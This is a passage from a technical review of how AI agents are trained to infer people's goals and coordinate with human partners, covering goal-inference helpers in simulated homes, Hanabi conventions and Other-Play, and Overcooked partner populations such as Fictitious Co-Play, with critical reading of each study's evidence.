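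Automatic adjustment, the last ingredient, also keeps the agent watching the bot. Without it, in a small empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, then to remember the order after the bot had left. Finally it learned to find the order by trying spheres, and the metric fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising past the bot's. Every agent that learned to experiment this way had first learned to follow the bot.

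Bhoopchand and colleagues welcomed that last phase as an example of learning, but they prevented it in the final agent by making the tasks harder as the agent improved. Reward alone teaches an agent to watch a demonstrator only while watching brings more reward than trial and error. This could be a problem for a household assistant if mistakes had minor consequences in the simulator but serious ones in the kitchen, since training might then produce an agent that finds out what people want by getting it wrong a few times.

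Training the final agent took more than 300 hours at roughly four million steps an hour, or about 1.2 billion steps in total. These made up some 670,000 episodes, too many for people to have played the expert, so the expert had to be a program.

### From the bot to a recorded person

The researchers wanted to test the agent with a human demonstrator throughout training, but a person could not always be available. Instead, one team member who knew the correct order played every test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recordings as demonstrations. They let the agent pass through the recorded figure so that collisions would not knock the figure off course. A recording used in place of a live person is called a *human proxy*.

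In the 2022 preprint, the metric reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. That is higher than perfect following alone would give, so the agent must have remembered part of what it saw. The test worlds were larger than any it had trained in, and the team's best agents had never trained on games with four spheres. The metric was lower in worlds with five spheres. Performance also dropped as worlds grew, probably because a complete lap takes longer in a large world and the agent has to remember more.

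This is direct evidence that an agent trained only with a script can learn from a person's movements, which was far from certain. But the recorded player behaved much like a script, going efficiently to the right spheres apart from a few seconds of getting their bearings at the start and slight changes of path on each lap. Because the movements were recorded, the player also could not wait for an agent that fell behind. The 0.85 comes from a single training run, and the researchers acknowledge that one team member cannot represent a population.

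A separate test measured how long the agent could remember a demonstration. The demonstrator was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several 900-step periods after the demonstrator left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. This was true for both bot and human demonstrations.

### Is the agent really using the demonstration?

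An agent might score better with an expert present even if it doesn't learn the order from the expert. For instance, the expert's arrival could prompt the agent to start exploring. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test that biologists used on budgerigars in the 1960s. The experimenter picks a task with two equally good solutions, shows each animal one of them, and sees which one it uses.

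GoalCycle3D has two such solutions because the agent is rewarded for following the order in either direction. Over 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one direction or the other, and every correct lap that the agent completed was in the direction it had seen. This shows that the agent got the order from the bot, since an agent that worked it out independently would have had no reason to match the bot each time. Because the test counts only completed correct laps, it doesn't show how often the agent succeeded.

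The preprint also reports tests in which the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements. The agent had never encountered such noise in training, but it could still learn the order and recall it later with up to 30 per cent noise. At 50 per cent, it could follow the bot while the bot was present but could not continue alone. Above 50 per cent, the bot's own behaviour was too erratic to be useful.

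This is encouraging for at least some of the random slips described in the previous section. Noise of this kind makes a demonstrator stagger on the way to the right sphere, and is much less like the error of a person who walks confidently to the wrong one.

### Copying a wrong demonstration

For that case, the researchers had the bot visit the spheres in a wrong order for half an episode and then vanish. The agent followed it, losing points, and kept repeating the wrong order after the bot had gone. In another episode, the bot started with the correct order and switched to a wrong one halfway through, and the agent switched with it. Both examples are single episodes, and the researchers don't report how often the agent does this.

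Bhoopchand and colleagues find the behaviour unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They class it as *objective misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent had learned to do what the expert does, which in training had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

The agent had evidence of the mistake, because its last reward was one of its inputs and it lost a point for every wrong sphere. In training, though, an agent that lost a point beside the bot had almost certainly strayed from the bot's path and needed to follow more closely. The preprint weakly suggests that the network had learned to discount such losses. One unit in its memory became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A lost point weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when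 the bot was present. This evidence is limited because it comes from one unit in one agent.

Whether copying the order counts as bad goal inference depends on the agent's job. The order was wrong only because it earned the agent no points. If a person had wanted the spheres visited in that order, an assistant that copied it would have been doing well. Copying does harm when the demonstrator has made a mistake. For example, a person who once puts a saucepan in the wrong cupboard does not want a robot to keep putting it there.

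The researchers propose, but did not test, training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. The agent should then learn whom to copy, what to take from them and when to explore for itself. This fits what is known about meta-training, since the agent would meet episodes in which copying loses points and could learn to respond to the loss. But the agent has to see its score to do this, and a household assistant would not have one. It would have to recognise a mistake from the person's behaviour, for example when they come back and move the saucepan.

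Bhoopchand and colleagues also cannot tell whether the agent remembers the order of the colours or just a path. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping the order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would then go to the old positions. This may be the most important experiment missing from the study for anyone who wants an assistant to understand goals, because a memorised path is useless once someone moves the objects.

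### Planners as demonstrators in the home

The DeepMind method needs an expert that plays well, and according to the preprint, people usually can't write one by hand in harder domains. The method also assumes that all the goals are visible and that every action can be undone, but neither is true of housework. Researchers working on household assistance mostly use a *planner* as the demonstrator. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a given goal, so one planner can demonstrate hundreds of different chores.

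*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern with a challenge in simulated apartments. A helper watches a human-like agent do a chore once, infers the agent's goal, and then has to help it with the same chore in a home the helper has not seen before. The researchers tested helpers with both the human-like agent and real people, using objective measures and users' ratings. The best helper planned for the single goal it inferred to be most probable. When that inference was wrong, its help could be counterproductive, and it sometimes undid finished work.

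A helper usually can't expect a complete demonstration beforehand, since a person who has just laid the table does not need help laying it. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the demonstration. In its version of the task, Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has to infer the goal while helping with the chore. There are 661 possible goals, such as putting two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the coffee table, or putting some mixture of three to seven items in the fridge. The helper may be unsure about which objects the person needs, how many of them, or where they should go.

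The NOPA helper infers the person's goal in two steps. First, a neural network trained on 6,000 episodes of a planner doing chores alone proposes 20 goals based on how the apartment has changed since the start. Then, for each proposed goal, the helper uses a planner to predict the person's next 15 steps, and it discards the goal as soon as the person does something the planner didn't predict. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 new ones.

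In one episode, the simulated person headed towards the dishwasher, and the helper discarded goals that involved the apples and salmon lying nearby. When the person picked up a fork, all the remaining goals involved laying a table, so the helper went to fetch a plate before it had inferred which table.

To choose what to do, the helper gives each possible piece of help $e$, such as bringing a plate, a value of roughly

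$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\big(L_D(e) - L_A(e),\, 0\big) - L_A(e).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining goals that require $e$, and $L_D(e)$ and $L_A(e)$ are the numbers of steps that the demonstrator (the person) and the assistant (the helper) would need to do $e$. (The full formula also has a penalty for disturbing the apartment.) Suppose the person would need 30 steps to fetch a plate and the helper would need 10. If 18 of the 20 goals require the plate, its value is $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$, and the helper fetches it. If only 8 do, the value is $-2$, and the helper should wait. The same calculation leads the helper to hand the person a plate when the right table is unclear. The penalty leads it to return a fork that turns out not to be needed.

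Puig and colleagues measured the accuracy of the inferred goals with the F1 score, which is high only when the helper names most of the right items and few wrong ones. Early in the task, the NOPA helper was more accurate than every alternative they tried. Without the step that discards goals, accuracy took longer to rise and the helper saved much less time.

All of that comes from simulated people, and the planner that predicts the person's next steps is the same one that controls the simulated person. The helper's likelihood therefore matches the demonstrator's almost exactly, which will never be true of a real user. If a real person took a detour, the helper would immediately discard their true goal. This is the zero-probability problem from the previous section, but the NOPA helper can recover because the network can propose the same goal again in the next batch.

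### Household helpers with real people

Puig and colleagues also tested the helper with ten people who had never seen the system, in 40 trials based on ten of the test chores. In each trial, a participant did a chore alone or with one of three helpers: the NOPA helper, one that planned for the single most probable goal, and one that picked a goal at random. Participants did not know which helper they had. The researchers measured *speedup*, which is the number of steps the chore takes alone divided by the number it takes with help, minus one. A chore that takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help has a speedup of 0.25, or 25 per cent.

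The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated person. The NOPA helper's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner on the same ten chores ($t(9) = 0.87$, $p = 0.40$). This is encouraging, especially since the helper's expectations matched the planner so closely. But with only ten chores, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. With forty trials, each chore was also run only about once per condition, so one slow participant working alone could inflate a helper's measured speedup.

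Some later work in the same simulated homes sets a different problem. In *GOMA* (2024), the helper infers what a person is doing and decides what to tell them, such as where to find a glass. The simulated person, again a planner, was used in 25 test scenarios, and a further experiment had 12 human participants. But the simulated person asks for help by naming part of the goal and answers the helper's questions, so the helper doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. *Communicative Watch-And-Help* removes the hidden goal. As *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes it, the agents receive a common goal at the start and then discuss how to achieve it. A high score there is therefore evidence of good coordination but not of goal inference.

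*MindZero*, whose block-matching game appeared earlier, returns to the hidden goal. Its researchers trained small language models to watch a person and list possible goals $\theta_i$ with probabilities $q_i$. Nobody told the models the true goals during training. The reward was

$$R = \sum_i q_i\big[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i) + \log P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where $P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i)$ is the probability of the person's actions so far if $\theta_i$ were the goal, and $P(\theta_i)$ is how plausible the goal is to begin with. For a given list of goals, $R$ is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to $P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)$, which is what Bayes' rule prescribes. The plausibility term, $\log P(\theta_i)$, stops the model from cheating. Without it, a goal that included every object in the apartment would explain almost anything a person did. The last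 sum, the entropy of the probabilities, discourages the model from becoming certain of one goal too early.

In the household version, a much larger language model estimated these probabilities, so the helper could judge an action without relying on the planner's exact behaviour. The training actions still came from a planner, in just 20 episodes. In 16 test episodes with simulated people, the best small model achieved a speedup of 19.1 per cent, up from 2.3 per cent before training. The commercial models Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, which had no special training, achieved 17.7 and 9.4 per cent. Considering several possible goals was important, as a version that named only the most likely one achieved 10.3 per cent. The test was meant to use unfamiliar apartments, but the paper's appendix lists one apartment in both the training and test sets.

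The results in the block game look better still, but only simulated people took part. On questions with two possible answers about which block the person wanted, the trained models were right 95.0 and 92.3 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 and 43.3 per cent before training. As helpers, they achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, while the two commercial models achieved none because their guesses about the goal kept changing. The comparison of helpers was uneven because the researchers had told only their own models that the person always picks up the nearer block first. The scripted person did this, but a real person might well do otherwise.

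In an experiment with the household version, twelve students at Johns Hopkins University did four chores from the test set, alone and with three different helpers. The average numbers of steps were as follows:

| Chore | Alone | Untrained small model | Trained small model | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Task 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| Task 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
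| Task 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

The trained model's average speedup was 19.7 per cent, almost the same as with simulated people, and it helped with all four chores. The untrained model averaged 2.6 per cent and slowed people down on two of the chores. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 23.4 per cent, and the difference between it and the trained model was not statistically significant.

The average of 19.7 per cent comes from only four chores and has a standard error of 6.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about zero to 40 per cent. The advantage over the untrained model is more certain because it appears in every row. The simulated result of 19.1 per cent comes from all 16 test episodes, so its closeness to 19.7 may be partly luck. The NOPA experiment is better matched because it compared people and the planner on the same chores.

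Both experiments measured how much time the helper saved, not how well it inferred a live person's goal. Both also assigned people their goals and had them act inside the simulator. In the MindZero study, the screen listed the objects in view, the available actions and progress towards the goal. Participants could fetch things in an unexpected order or take a roundabout route, but they could not fumble with a cupboard door, point at a plate or forget why they had entered the kitchen.

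## Training with a partner that learns alongside the agent

DeepMind's scripted bot took the same route to the next sphere whether or not an agent was watching. A demonstrator trained alongside the agent can adapt to it. Training can push the demonstrator towards whatever behaviour helps the agent most, so designers don't have to decide in advance what a clear demonstration looks like. But the pair may settle on signals that only they can interpret.

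Woodward and colleagues trained their fruit-collecting assistant alongside a demonstrator that was also learning. Unlike the DeepMind agent, the assistant could not learn to find the right fruit by trial and error, because the program hid the reward until the episode ended. It had to watch the demonstrator, which received the same reward and so earned more by making its goal easy to infer.

The corridor game of Woodward and colleagues shows how communication can start from nothing. Early in training, the demonstrator learned to collect good objects by itself, and the assistant learned to tell from those trips which class was good. From then on the demonstrator gained more by signalling than by collecting, because each of its own moves carried a penalty of a tenth of a point. By the end of training it moved about 4 times per episode, compared with 29 for a demonstrator trained alone, and it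 waited for the assistant to cross the corridor even when a good object was beside it. Occasionally it signalled again after the assistant made a mistake.

A demonstrator that has stopped learning can't develop a private code with the helper, but it also can't learn to make its goals clearer. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper to assist four agents whose behavior was fixed. Each agent always headed for its own goal on a small grid, unaware of the helper. The helper watched the opening steps of four earlier trips, then decided whether to accept a penalty to open a shortcut through a wall. Its average return was −4.66, compared with −4.82 for a helper that had not watched and −4.48 for one that knew the goal. Training the helper beforehand to predict the agents' moves raised its return to −4.59.

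### Showing, following and asking

The longer fruit-collecting paper reports four experiments, each with ten separately trained pairs. In the first, ten objects of two kinds lay on a five-by-five grid, and a game lasted ten steps. With no penalty for moving, demonstrators trained alone averaged 4.0 points and pairs averaged 4.6, close to the 4.9 averaged by pairs whose assistant also knew which kind was right. The researchers then subtracted 0.4 points for each of the demonstrator's moves. Demonstrators trained alone averaged 1.2 points under this penalty, while pairs averaged 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2.

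In the second experiment, each player could see only one cell in every direction, and the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to walk with the demonstrator until it saw a move that showed which of the two kinds of object to collect, and then went off to collect by itself. The reward came only from collecting objects, not from following, but an assistant that lost sight of the demonstrator could not tell which ones to collect.

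In the third experiment, the assistant learned to ask something like a question. The players shared an L-shaped corridor of three cells with a single object, and in half of the games the assistant already knew which kind of object was worth collecting. The demonstrator lost points for moving, so it did better to wait than to volunteer information that the assistant might not need. When the assistant did not know the right kind, it stepped into the demonstrator's view. The demonstrator then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

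Strikingly, all this emerged from a reward for collecting objects. But people never played those three games, and a person who did not know the code might easily think an assistant stepping into view was simply in the way.

### Ten people take the demonstrator's place

People did play the fourth game, the one with lemons and plums. Here the agents saw the grid as images, which made training unstable, partly because each agent had to predict a shared reward that also depended on the other's moves. Woodward and colleagues therefore split the estimated value of a pair of moves into a shared part and a part for each player:

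$$Q \approx V(h^D, h^A) + G_D(h^D, a^D) + G_A(h^A, a^A).$$

Here $h^D$ and $h^A$ are what the demonstrator and the assistant have observed so far, and $V$ estimates how well the game is going for both. $G_D$ and $G_A$ measure how each player's move compares with the best one it could have made. Only training uses $V$, so the assistant can later play without access to the demonstrator's observations. Even with this change, 64 per cent of training runs failed, so the ten assistants that people played with came from the minority of runs that did not fail.

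Ten people who were unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, in random order. The average scores per game were as follows:

| Players | Total | From the demonstrator | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Person and assistant, without the failed games | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
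| Artificial demonstrator alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. This is good evidence that an assistant trained only with an artificial partner can learn from human players, although people gained less from its help (0.4 points) than the training partner did (0.7 points).

The failed games account for the difference, at least arithmetically. In about 24 of the 200 games with people (12 per cent), the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. The rounded averages imply that in those games the person earned about 3.6 points and the assistant lost about 3, leaving the pair with roughly half a point, far less than the person would have earned alone. The assistant received no signal during the game that it was losing points, so it could have corrected itself only by reading the person's later moves differently.

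Without those games, the average with people was 4.7, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.6 with the training partner. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated with people as well as with their training partners, and that the loss came from misreading the goal. They attribute the misreading to *co-adaptation*, meaning that each assistant had adapted to the particular demonstrator it trained with.

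That conclusion is plausible, but dropping the failed games selects on the outcome. Removing the games in which the assistant did worst raises the average, whatever caused the failures. A fair comparison would remove the same kind of game from the training partner's record, and if there were any, that average would rise above 4.6 too. The removed games may also have been harder in other ways, which would leave only the easier games in the average. Perhaps the fruit was placed so that the first steps fitted both goals, or the person moved erratically, which would have hurt coordination as well.

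The filter also misses some errors of inference, because games in which an assistant started on the wrong fruit and then switched stayed in the average. With only ten people, finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two scores are equal. A cleaner test would tell the assistant the right fruit and then let it play with people, as the researchers did with artificial demonstrators in the first experiment. Any remaining gap would have to come from coordination. Until someone runs that test, the 12 per cent figure is best read as a measure of complete failures. It is strong evidence that such failures lower scores considerably, but weaker evidence that the assistants had no other trouble with people.

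### How private conventions form

Woodward and colleagues saw co-adaptation most clearly in the second experiment, where the players could barely see. The agents in a pair tended to make their first move in the same direction every time, but that direction differed between training runs. Moving together presumably kept the demonstrator in the assistant's sight. If a person went the other way, the assistant would have nothing to watch.

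A small model shows why training settles on such a habit. Suppose there are only two directions, the demonstrator goes left first with probability $p$, and the assistant goes left first with probability $q$. They stay together with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is $2q - 1$. If the assistant goes left even slightly more than half the time, the demonstrator gains by going left more often, which gives the assistant a reason to do the same. A chance imbalance at the start of training therefore grows until both always go left or both always go right. Both habits earn the pair the maximum reward, so training favors neither, and two agents from different runs will agree only half the time.

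Hints in the card game Hanabi work the same way, with far more room for arbitrary choices. A player can spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and the game ends early after three wrong plays. Since there are too few hints to describe every card, teams benefit from giving them extra meanings. For example, a "red" or "yellow" hint can mean that the partner's newest card is playable.

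Bard and colleagues found in 2019 that agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what went wrong. One agent would hint a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Agents averaged about 24 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.5 in *cross-play*, where separately trained agents play together.

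### Shuffling the colours

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Other-Play*, which they explain with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score a point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only guess, and will match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, agents trained together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, and agents from different training runs will average about 0.11 points when paired. Two strangers who think about each other should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can identify without agreeing beforehand.

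To train agents that make this kind of choice, Other-Play uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. The agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the names of the five colours separately for each player in every training game. If "red" to one player may be "blue" to the other, neither can use the word as a code for the newest card.

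| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. It helped a great deal on its own, probably because it ties the meaning of a hint to facts about the cards.

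The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play, and did better with Other-Play in 15 of 20 comparisons on matched decks. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, where regular players may share their own conventions.

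The self-play agent's results also show that cross-play scores may be a poor predictor of how well an agent plays with people. The agent averaged 24 points with itself, 21 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, and 9 with people. Agents trained by the same method can share habits that people don't have.

Shuffling the colours does not remove every private code either. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", which works however the colours are renamed. Other-Play would also have no reason to remove the standing-still signal in the corridor game, because the signal is the same for both classes and both ends of the corridor.

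Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard in general. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that doesn't need the list. In k-level reasoning, each agent learns to respond to an agent one level simpler than itself. Hu and colleagues tried this in 2020 and got poor cross-play results. The 2022 paper trained all the levels at once and got competitive results, including when the agents were paired with a program that imitates human play.

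### Do people want such a partner?

People can score well with an agent and still feel that it does not understand them. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program, without being told which was which. The scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.709$), but people preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about topics such as trust, reliability and which agent understood them better. One participant said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference despite scoring 35 points in total with it and 70 with Other-Play.

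Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. They expect hints to have certain meanings, and the agent did not follow those conventions. Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who were also trained to play with strangers. Human Hanabi players, however, usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards.

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played four games with each of two agents. People gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by *off-belief learning*. The simplest of these agents acts only on what a hint literally reveals, and each more advanced one assumes its partner is one step simpler than itself. So people can prefer a learned partner to a hand-written one, which the 2021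 study had left in doubt.

SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings, whereas people in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot. Oddly, the paper presents this result as support for the earlier finding. A difference in participants may explain the change. Most of the 2021 group were experienced players, and the novices among them had also rated the two agents about equally.

Scores again predicted ratings poorly. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between a pair's score and the person's teamwork rating was 0.20. An agent's score with other kinds of artificial agents barely correlated with its rating (0.05). Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. In 43 per cent of the cases where a person marked an agent's card play as questionable, the information available to the agent was already enough to show that the card was unplayable.

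Until recently, other researchers could not easily check such results because the recordings of human Hanabi games and the programs built from them were private. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a shared test with human proxies and compares off-belief learning with agents trained on human data and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

### Three kinds of partner in Overcooked

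Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at Go, but it fails with human partners. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the difference between competing and cooperating. In a competitive game, the program prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help. In their example, the program expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. When the players share a reward, the program chooses a move that would earn them 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

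The researchers built their simplified version of Overcooked to measure the effect. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns them both 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of it. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks constantly get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so neither can finish a soup alone.

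For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of partner:

- copies of themselves, in self-play;
- a population of three learning agents, in which an altered copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst (*population-based training*);
- a behaviour-cloned partner, which imitated recorded human play.

The researchers used half of the human recordings to train the behaviour-cloned partner and the other half to train a second clone, which served as the human proxy in tests, so no agent trained with the proxy. The clones were crude and sometimes walked into an obstacle repeatedly, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a clone from the beginning tended to let the clone do the cooking, so training started with self-play and switched gradually to the clone.

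When paired with the human proxy, the agents from self-play and population-based training did far worse than with their own partners. They struggled to match even a clone that only imitated people. The agents trained with the behaviour-cloned partner did much better, but not as well as agents trained with the proxy itself.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Overall, the type of agent had a significant effect on the score ($F(2, 224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$). Agents trained with the clone scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play ($p = 0.01$) or population-based training ($p < 0.01$), but their advantage was smaller than with the proxy.

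As in the fruit-collecting study, part of the result depends on which games the researchers counted. They removed 41 recordings. Some were broken, and the rest came from people who were not trying to cook and mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold ($p = 0.06$). Removing people who ignored the task is reasonable, but the researchers chose which games to remove after seeing them, and an agent in a real kitchen would meet such people too.

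The agents' habits were much like the first-step habits in the fruit-collecting game. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, self-play and population-trained agents usually moved as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the clone used both pots and often adapted to the person's choice of route.

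People's willingness to give way may explain why the gap was smaller with them than with the proxy. Real players learned during the game what a stubborn agent would do and worked around it, which the proxy could not do. A team can therefore score respectably even if the agent understands its partner badly. In a hidden-goal task, a person can compensate less, because walking around an assistant does not stop it from collecting plums.

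It is less certain that the clone helped because it resembled people. A clone makes more random moves than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters more situations, and that alone may make the agent more robust. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-based training should also have made agents more robust but did not solve the problem. However, a population of three similar agents is a weak test. Gessler and colleagues later found that unfamiliar states cause most failures between artificial partners in Overcooked, which makes the explanation more credible, though they also built kitchens in which wide experience of states was not enough. Training an agent with a partner that moved as erratically as the clone but did not imitate people would have separated the two explanations, but Carroll and colleagues did not do this.

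## Training with many different partners

Population-based training did poorly with people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, but their population had only three agents, which trained together and came to play alike. A *partner population* can be far more varied if its members train separately, so most later methods work in two stages. Engineers first train the partners this way and freeze their weights. They then train one new agent, which plays with a different partner in each episode and has to adapt because the frozen partners can't.

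If $\mathcal{P}$ is the population and $J(\pi_A, \pi_i)$ is the expected return when the agent plays with partner $i$, the second stage looks for the agent policy $\pi_A$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_i)\big].$$

Because the agent doesn't know which partner it has drawn, the second stage is a form of meta-training, with the partner's habits in place of the hidden goal. An agent with a memory can earn more reward by noticing early that its partner circles the kitchen clockwise and doing the same. The aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner the agent never met in training, without practicing together first.

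### Unfinished agents as unskilled people

The best-known version is *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), which Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind developed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents by self-play, varying only the random starting weights. That is enough to produce different conventions, such as whether two cooks who meet head-on pass on the left or the right. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs.

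The unfinished versions stand in for unskilled people. A fully trained partner always does its share, so an agent that meets only such partners never has to cope with one that blocks the corridor or leaves a pot half full. Untrained partners act more or less at random, and half-trained ones do only part of the job. To score with them, the agent must learn to walk round a partner that is in the way and finish what it has left undone. Human beginners get similar results for a different reason, since a person who fumbles with the keys still knows that the soup needs serving.

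Strouse and colleagues checked how much the unfinished versions mattered by counting the average number of soups that pairs delivered:

| Partners in training | With a human proxy | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Agents at all three stages (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
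| Agents at all three stages, with varied designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

FCP agents had trained with untrained partners, so their high score in the last column is expected. The first column is more informative because the proxy imitated recorded human play. In that column, agents trained only with 32 skilled partners with different conventions scored less than half as much as agents that also trained with unfinished versions of those partners. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar states cause most failures in Overcooked, since an unskilled partner creates many states that two experts would never reach.

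In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a co-trained population or with a behaviour-cloned partner (every $p < 0.001$), and people preferred the FCP agent to each of the others. FCP agents were also closer to people in how evenly they used the two pots. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used), people scored 0.14 and FCP agents 0.11, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

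The win over the behaviour-cloned partner is less decisive than it looks, because Strouse and colleagues compared a large artificial population with a rather poor model of people. They had recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the clone.

### Making the partners more different

Agents with different starting weights may still end up playing alike. To prevent this, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, give each partner a bonus for unusual behaviour. Their method, MEP, averages the policies in the population into one policy $\bar\pi$ and rewards each partner with

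$$R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The bonus is large when few members of the population would have made the same move, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The bonus raises the entropy of $\bar\pi$, where entropy measures how spread out the population's choices are.

But high entropy can come from noise. If one partner always turns left and another always turns right, their average choice is an even split. Two identical partners who each toss a coin have the same average, so they get the same bonus. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, where the cooks move around a long central counter, the two largest bonus weights raised the entropy to 1.791. The highest possible value for six actions is $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$, so the population's average choice was practically random.

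MEP also pairs the agent with difficult partners more often. If the agent met all partners equally often, it could raise its average score by doing very well with the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, CoMeDi, which trains agents to score well with their own copies and badly with one another. If one agent already circles clockwise, a second agent that did the same would score too well with it, so the second has to find a different way to work. This objective could also reward agents for sabotaging the game whenever their partner isn't their own copy, so CoMeDi adds a term to discourage that.

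Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, fills the gaps between existing partners with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a recorded game $\tau$ into a code $z$ of 16 numbers, and the decoder predicts the player's next move from the code and the game so far. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0:t-1})\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

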